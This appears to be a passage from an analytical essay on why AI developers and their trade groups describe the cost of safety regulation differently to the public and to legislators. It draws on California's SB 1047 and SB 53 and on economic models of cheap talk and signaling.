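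Thresholds don't remove the effect entirely. The $10 million in the example would be about 2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold, with $501 million, but 0.015% for Anthropic, whose revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. In practice, few companies are near the threshold. When SB 53 passed, only five companies met its conditions for the full duties, and all of them were large or backed by very rich investors.

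*The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, an August 2024 essay on the fight over SB 1047, gives liability as another reason for the opposition. A licensing system might favour established companies, but "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability".

This is a good explanation because liability, unlike a fixed cost, grows with the number of people who use a model and with the wealth of the company that made it. If a startup worth $20 million loses a $5 billion lawsuit, it goes bankrupt and its owners lose $20 million, whereas a company worth $1 trillion has to pay the whole $5 billion.

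The same difference can explain OpenAI's record. Altman asked Congress to require licences in 2023, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which included liability rules, in 2024. A wish to raise rivals' costs could explain both positions, but so could OpenAI's stated preference for federal law. Altman had suggested licences only for the most powerful systems, which would have exempted most small companies.

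A rule can also cost equally large competitors more if they are less prepared. SB 53 would have cost a rival without a safety framework more than it cost Anthropic, so what Anthropic called a level playing field would also have improved its own competitive position.

We can't tell from Anthropic's endorsement whether it wanted to protect the public or burden its rivals, because the same law would do both. A developer that wanted only to burden its rivals would support rules it already follows and avoid new ones. Anthropic's support for a waiting period much longer than its own counts against that motive, but two of Amodei's other proposals are compatible with it, because they closely match what the company already does.

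The theory fits Amodei's proposals on China better. According to InfoCom, he wants the United States to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres from China, and do more to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. These measures would make AI more expensive for Anthropic's Chinese competitors and would cost Anthropic comparatively little.

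Amodei says a larger American lead would give companies time to develop their models more carefully. This fits Anthropic's view that it can't pause for long while others go ahead. But the companies would benefit commercially from a larger lead whether or not they used the extra time for safety.

### Different departments, different answers

None of this requires anyone to lie. The people who speak to each audience usually come from different departments, and they know different things.

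A company will seem to have changed its position on cost if a journalist asks a safety researcher and a legislator hears from a lawyer, even when both employees answer honestly. The researcher knows how many chips a test needs but may never have read the bill. The lawyer has read it closely and has to consider how a hostile official could use each clause. Employees also judge delays differently, since a finance director sees the total cost while an engineer mostly sees the faults the team had time to fix.

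Lawyers may also fear a law more than the chance of a penalty justifies. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 sharply limited the penalties a company could face before any harm had occurred. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reports that the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen still expected the bill to change companies' behaviour because "fancy lawyers will scare most companies into complying". If he is right, a company whose lawyers have told it to do more than a law requires could sincerely tell legislators that the law will be expensive.

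Disagreement about the danger itself can have a larger effect on the stated cost. Anthropic told investors that people "within our organization" had raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. Two colleagues could agree on every detail of a liability rule but estimate its cost very differently because they disagree about the chance of a disaster.

But if honest disagreement were the only cause, companies' cost estimates would err in both directions. A company would sometimes tell legislators that a bill it opposed would cost little to comply with, or tell the public that its safety work had cost less than people thought. Companies rarely do either. OpenAI came closest when it told California that the European code already contained similar requirements, but it did so to argue for an exemption.

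The most likely reason the stated cost varies by audience is that employees speak honestly but the company chooses who speaks. Managers don't have to tell the lawyer to exaggerate if they can send the lawyer to the hearing and the safety researcher to the press interview. A legislator who asks for an itemised estimate could avoid this by requiring the safety, legal and finance departments to approve it together. The company would then have to resolve its internal disagreements about cost before it answered, or admit that it had not.

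## Why inconsistent claims persist when both are public

Developers' blog posts are public, and so are the letters that companies and trade groups send to legislators. If a company tells the public that it already does extensive safety work and tells legislators that a law requiring that work would be a heavy burden, a critic can easily compare the two statements. Senator Wiener did something similar in 2024, when he answered OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 by pointing to commitments that large labs had already made. Yet companies and their trade groups have not been pushed by this publicity to explain how the two kinds of claim fit together.

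### One speaker and two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents a simple model of this problem. A speaker knows a fact that two listeners don't, and each listener has to choose between two actions. The speaker's statements are all cheap talk. One example is a firm that always wants a high bond rating and low wage demands, so it would like the rating agency to think it is doing well and the union to think it is not.

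Suppose a developer may or may not already do the safety work that a proposed law would require. It gains 3 if the public believes it does the work. It also gains if legislators believe it doesn't, because the law then looks costly and they may drop it. This second gain is 1 for a developer that does the work, since the law would change little for it, and 5 for one that doesn't, since the law would force it to start paying for the work.

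If the developer speaks only to the public, it will claim to do the work whether or not it does, because it gains 3 either way, so the public learns nothing from the claim. If it speaks only to legislators, it will say that it doesn't do the work, because it gains 1 or 5, so legislators learn nothing either.

Suppose the developer makes a single statement that both audiences hear. If the developer does the work, it gains 3 by saying so and 1 by denying it. If it doesn't do the work, it gains 5 by admitting this and 3 by lying. It gains more by telling the truth in both cases, so both audiences can believe the statement. The developer wants to mislead the two audiences in opposite directions, which it can't do with a single statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this effect "mutual discipline".

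This result holds only if a developer that does the safety work values the public's trust more than legislators' sympathy, and one that doesn't values it less. If a law were so light that avoiding it was worth only 2 to a careless developer, that developer would tell everyone it did the work. If a bill carried so much liability that defeating it was worth 4 even to a careful developer, that developer would play down its safety work. In either case, nobody could rely on the public statement. SB 53, with its low fines, may be close to the first situation, and SB 1047 may have been close to the second for a company that feared its liability rules.

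Even with the original numbers, the model doesn't guarantee honesty. It always has another equilibrium, in which the listeners expect empty talk and ignore it, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Gibbons's model also leaves out reputation. A developer that will face the same legislators next year has more reason to be honest than the speaker in the model.

Later research supports this result. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) extends an earlier, more general model of cheap talk to several listeners, and also finds that public statements can be informative where private ones can't. Battaglini and Makarov tested the idea in a laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. Players passed on more information in games where honest communication was possible in theory, and adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the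 first. However, a company with a legal department may be more calculating than the people in an experiment.

### Two statements that everyone can read

Nothing forces a developer to be consistent when it can write one statement for the public and another for legislators. It can tell the public that it does the safety work and let legislators think that it doesn't.

| The developer's gain | Truth, heard by both | Lie, heard by both | A separate statement to each, if both believe it |
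|---|---|---|---|
| It does the work | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| It doesn't do the work | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Listeners who understood the developer's incentives would not believe the separate statements and would keep their earlier views. But the developer loses nothing by making the statements, because if the audience ignores them, the company is in the same position as if it had said nothing.

In the model, a public statement constrains the speaker because both listeners hear it and act on it. But few of a developer's customers will read a legislative committee's file, and a legislator with hundreds of bills to read may not look up an old blog post. A pledge and a lobbying letter can therefore work much like private messages, even though both are on the internet.

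Opponents sometimes put the two claims side by side, as Wiener and the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act did. But the company can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it was warning about lawsuits or paperwork rather than safety work, a possibility the model leaves out. Legislators who hear that a bill would be expensive therefore can't conclude that the speaker neglects safety, so a company can complain vaguely about cost to any audience without risk.

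### When staying vague beats telling the truth

A developer may even prefer to tell neither the public nor legislators anything useful. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that a given developer does the safety work. The public trusts a developer if it thinks the chance is at least 40%. Legislators worry more about driving companies away, so they consider the law cheap to comply with only if the chance is at least 70%. If the developer tells them nothing new, the public trusts it and legislators don't consider the law cheap.

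If they have no other information, the public trusts the developer and legislators treat the law as costly. The developer benefits from both without saying anything false. It gets 4 if it does the work and 8 if it doesn't, compared with 3 and 5, respectively, if it makes an honest public statement.

Farrell and Gibbons point out that everyone in this situation is acting rationally. The two audiences are worried about different mistakes. In their example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion. If the boss reveals who will get it, the other candidate leaves, but both stay if each thinks she has a decent chance, so the boss gains by "remaining inscrutable". Farrell and Gibbons expect such a speaker to avoid public statements, though the speaker may still be willing to make meaningless ones in private.

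This works only if opinion lies between the two thresholds. If everyone thought there was an 80% chance that the developer did the work, both audiences would assume that it did. A developer that didn't would then get 3 by staying vague and 5 by admitting it. Farrell and Gibbons argue that vagueness is unlikely to last in that case, because the speaker can point out that it would have no reason to make such an admission if it were false.

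The opponents of SB 1047 warned of high costs without saying how high. The lack of figures isn't strong evidence that they were vague on purpose, because their letters would look the same if nobody at the companies had worked out the cost.

A vague claim can also be the most precise one that listeners will believe. Farrell and Gibbons cite a model in which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can make credible claims about its future policy, but never completely precise ones. Anthropic's phrase "a reasonable burden" may have been as precise as California's legislators would have accepted from a company with an interest in the result. A precise number would have been more useful only if someone could check it.

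### What voluntary spending tells a regulator

A developer can also communicate by spending money on safety before any law requires it. Such spending is harder to fake than a statement, and a regulator may infer from it what a law would cost.

In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) asked why a firm would do more than the law requires and then welcome a stricter law. His model has two competing firms and two periods. Each firm can use a dirty technology or a clean one that may cost more. Both firms know whether the clean one is cheap or expensive, but the government doesn't.

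Denicolò makes several assumptions about the firms and the government:

- One firm can use the clean technology at a lower cost than its rival.
- That firm earns more under a strict law than without one, even if the clean technology is expensive, because the law hurts its rival more.
- The government wants what is best for society as a whole, and a strict law is worthwhile only if the clean technology is cheap.
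- The government starts out too pessimistic about the cost to regulate.

The government can't trust the efficient firm's claim that compliance is cheap, because the firm would say so whether or not it was true. But the firm can make its claim believable by adopting the clean technology early, while its rival still uses the dirty one, if doing so would be too expensive for a firm that was bluffing.

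One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows how the bluff can fail. The figures here are rescaled so that each firm earns 100 per period when both use the dirty technology. If the clean technology is cheap, adopting it early costs the efficient firm nothing, and its profit rises to about 156 once the law forces its rival to follow. If the clean technology is expensive, the firm earns only about 56 while it is the sole adopter, and about 127 under the law. By bluffing, it would therefore lose about 44 at first and gain about 27 later.

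Bluffing benefits the firm only if the second period counts for more than 1.65 times as much as the first, for example because it lasts longer. In that case, the firm sometimes bluffs, and the government may pass a strict law that does more harm than good. Below that level, the firm adopts early only when the clean technology really is cheap, so the government can safely regulate when it sees early adoption.

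Denicolò illustrates the theory with two cases. In 1992, California's air regulator introduced gasoline rules that observers expected to raise refining costs substantially. The oil industry's association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base its standard on that product. The chemical company DuPont similarly broke with an alliance of CFC producers and lobbied for tighter rules on these gases, which damage the ozone layer. It held patents on substitutes and gained market power once the rules passed.

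Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, a bill close to its existing practice, resembles Arco's support for the gasoline rules. But Denicolò assumes that the government can see which technology a firm uses, and this fits AI poorly. Legislators can read a developer's published framework or notice a delayed model, but they can't see how the developer allocates its chips.

The other doubtful assumption is that the efficient firm always gains from the law. Liability could make a law costly even for the best-prepared developer, so its support for one bill doesn't mean it would gain from every safety rule. Denicolò calls the conditions for his result restrictive and doesn't offer it as an explanation for all voluntary work.

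Heyes (2005), in *A signaling motive for self regulation in the shadow of coercion*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about what voluntary work reveals. He assumes that a currently unregulated activity may be regulated later. Under that assumption, firms that would find compliance expensive regulate themselves early to signal their high costs, so that the regulator treats them leniently if a law is passed.

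A firm could do more voluntarily to show that doing more is expensive, and so to win leniency. If leniency would save a high-cost firm $30 million and a low-cost firm $4 million, a voluntary programme that costs either firm $10 million is worth it only for the high-cost firm. The example fails if the programme is much more expensive for the high-cost firm, so the voluntary step has to cost less than full compliance with the law. Heyes also predicts that self-regulating firms may perform worse once the law is in force.

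A third explanation is that firms exceed the rules to stop stricter ones. Researchers writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019) argue that a firm may want to convince citizens, activists and politicians that it is solving the problem itself. They give the example of the e-cigarette company JUUL, which restricted sales of sweet and fruity flavours to prevent stronger measures such as a ban on all flavours.

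| Explanation | Which firm does voluntary work | What it hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Denicolò | One that can comply more cheaply than its rival | A stricter law for everyone |
| Heyes | One for which compliance would be expensive | Lenient treatment under a later law |
| Stanford GSB | One that wants to avoid stricter rules | No new law |

A legislator therefore can't tell from a developer's heavy safety spending alone whether a law would be cheap or expensive for that developer. The developer's later requests are a better clue. Anthropic asked California to pass SB 53, which fits Denicolò's explanation. OpenAI asked the state to accept its European and federal commitments instead, which looks more like a request for leniency, although OpenAI did not present itself as a high-cost firm.

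The business coalition against SB 1047 mentioned its members' support for voluntary commitments when it asked for a veto. This fits with using pledges to head off a law, although a company can also sincerely support a pledge and oppose a badly written bill.

### Speaking through a trade group

A company can publish its safety pledges under its own name and leave the warnings about cost to a trade group, so an outsider who compares the two will find that they come from different organizations.

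The veto request that the California Chamber of Commerce organised against SB 1047 shows how far joint lobbying can blur responsibility. One policy advocate at the Chamber signed it on behalf of 14 organisations. These included two technology groups, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, as well as groups for venture capital funds, advertisers, land title companies and women business owners. The Chamber wrote that "many of our members" had supported the White House commitments, but it didn't name them, and members could have supported the commitments without making any themselves.

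A group can also make a true statement about its members' costs without revealing what any particular member would pay. Suppose a group has ten members. Nine resemble Alder, the hypothetical developer that kept its pledge and would pay $3.7 million a year under a new law. The tenth resembles Birch, which broke its pledge and would pay $33 million. The group can truthfully warn that its members face costs of up to $33 million a year, though the average is about $6.6 million. The tenth member avoids admitting that it broke its pledge, and the other nine may benefit if the warning leads legislators to reject the bill.

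Developers sometimes disagree with the trade groups. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic as supporting SB 53 and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opposing it. The California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet would drop their opposition only if the bill was amended further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The split was wider in Illinois in 2026, when OpenAI joined Anthropic in backing a law that trade groups opposed.

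These disagreements are evidence that a trade group does not simply repeat the views of the largest developers. They also make other companies' silence harder to interpret, because a member that says nothing may agree with its group, or may disagree but want to avoid a public argument. A legislator could ask each frontier developer whether the group's cost claim describes its own costs. The company would then have to make the claim itself, and the public could compare it with the company's pledges.

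### The trade groups' answer

Trade groups can reply that they don't speak only for frontier developers. The California Chamber told Newsom that the effects of SB 1047 went "far beyond 'Big Tech'" and would reach startups, small businesses, independent labs and academics. These organisations build on the latest models or use them in research, so they could lose out if a developer withheld a model. None of them had made a pledge to the White House, so the Chamber's warning on their behalf didn't contradict one.

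CalChamber repeated this argument more cautiously after the veto, in a February 2025 issue page titled *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*. The previous September, it had written that the bill's impact went far beyond the largest companies. Now it wrote that the impact of such legislation "may not be so limited".

The argument is reasonable, but it partly depends on the large developers' own costs. SB 1047 would not have required a small firm that only uses a frontier model to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor. The firm would mainly have suffered if the developer raised its prices or withheld the model. If a developer like Alder passed its entire $3.7 million cost on to 10,000 business customers, each would pay $370 a year. A large harm to small firms therefore usually requires a large cost to the developer, and that cost depends on how much of the required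 work the developer already does.

Open models are the main exception. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from the download to offset the risk of a lawsuit. So even a careful developer might stop releasing models openly, and the startups that relied on those models would lose much more than $370. The Chamber had warned that the bill would prevent developers from releasing large models openly, and that risk is the best support for its claim about small firms.

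On its issue page, the Chamber also repeated its offer to support voluntary commitments through an executive order or a bill. It wanted rules that required certain best practices or prohibited certain uses, without regulating the models themselves. SB 53 partly met this request by letting developers decide what to put in their safety frameworks, but it made those frameworks enforceable with fines. The Chamber's continued opposition suggests that it cared about the difference between a promise and an enforceable duty even when the safety work was similar.

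### What a false statement costs

The penalty for a misleading statement depends heavily on where a company makes it. The version of SB 53 that the Assembly committee analysed in September 2025 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

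The rule covers many of the claims companies make in pledges. A large developer that announced a test, didn't run it and still claimed to be following its framework could face a fine. The rule isn't limited to official filings, so it can also apply to a press release or a blog post. The law's whistleblower protections make a false claim more likely to come to light.

Legislators narrowed the rule to address opponents' concerns, and it now exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The exemption makes sense, because without it a company might publish nothing for fear of an honest mistake. The rule also caps fines at $1 million, which is harder to defend as a deterrent for companies with billions in revenue.

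In the example with two audiences, suppose each point is worth $1 million. A developer that doesn't do the work gains $3 million by convincing the public that it does. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine of $1 million once, it would be $2 million better off. If the expected penalty were more than $3 million, a developer's public claim would become believable. Legislators could then rely on that claim and ignore whatever the company told them separately.

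SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements probably doesn't cover a company's prediction of what a bill would cost, because the prediction is about the bill, not how the company manages risk. The ban doesn't cover trade groups either, because it applies only to developers. The law therefore makes it riskier to exaggerate safety work than to exaggerate the burden of regulation.

Statements to investors carry much larger risks. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. If a false statement about safety costs caused a 1% loss on the $79 billion of shares Anthropic sold, buyers could seek about $790 million. This liability gives a company a strong reason to be accurate, but also a reason to be vague.

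The EU's AI Act also penalizes false answers. The Commission can request information from a developer to check whether it complies, and can fine it as much for incorrect or misleading answers as for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission might ask how a developer tests its models, but it has less reason to ask what the developer thinks the law costs.

Developers take the least risk when they make loose cost claims in lobbying letters. California's Political Reform Act bars lobbyists from deceiving officials about material facts, but a forecast without a figure is very hard to prove false, and if the bill fails, nobody will find out what it would have cost.

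Farrell and Gibbons describe a case in which a company can't easily please two audiences that rely on the same number. When prices are rising, a firm that holds goods in stock for a long time can report lower profits, and so pay less tax, by counting its newest and most expensive goods as sold first. Yet many firms in the 1970s were reluctant to switch to this method. One explanation is that investors saw the same profit figures as the tax authority, and the firms wanted investors to think their profits were high.

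Developers could face a similar conflict if they had to publish their safety spending and legislators used the figure as the baseline for new rules. Inflating it to impress the public would make the next safety law look cheaper, while understating it would make the company look careless. SB 53 doesn't require such a figure. Its transparency reports must summarise a large developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, but they don't have to include the costs.
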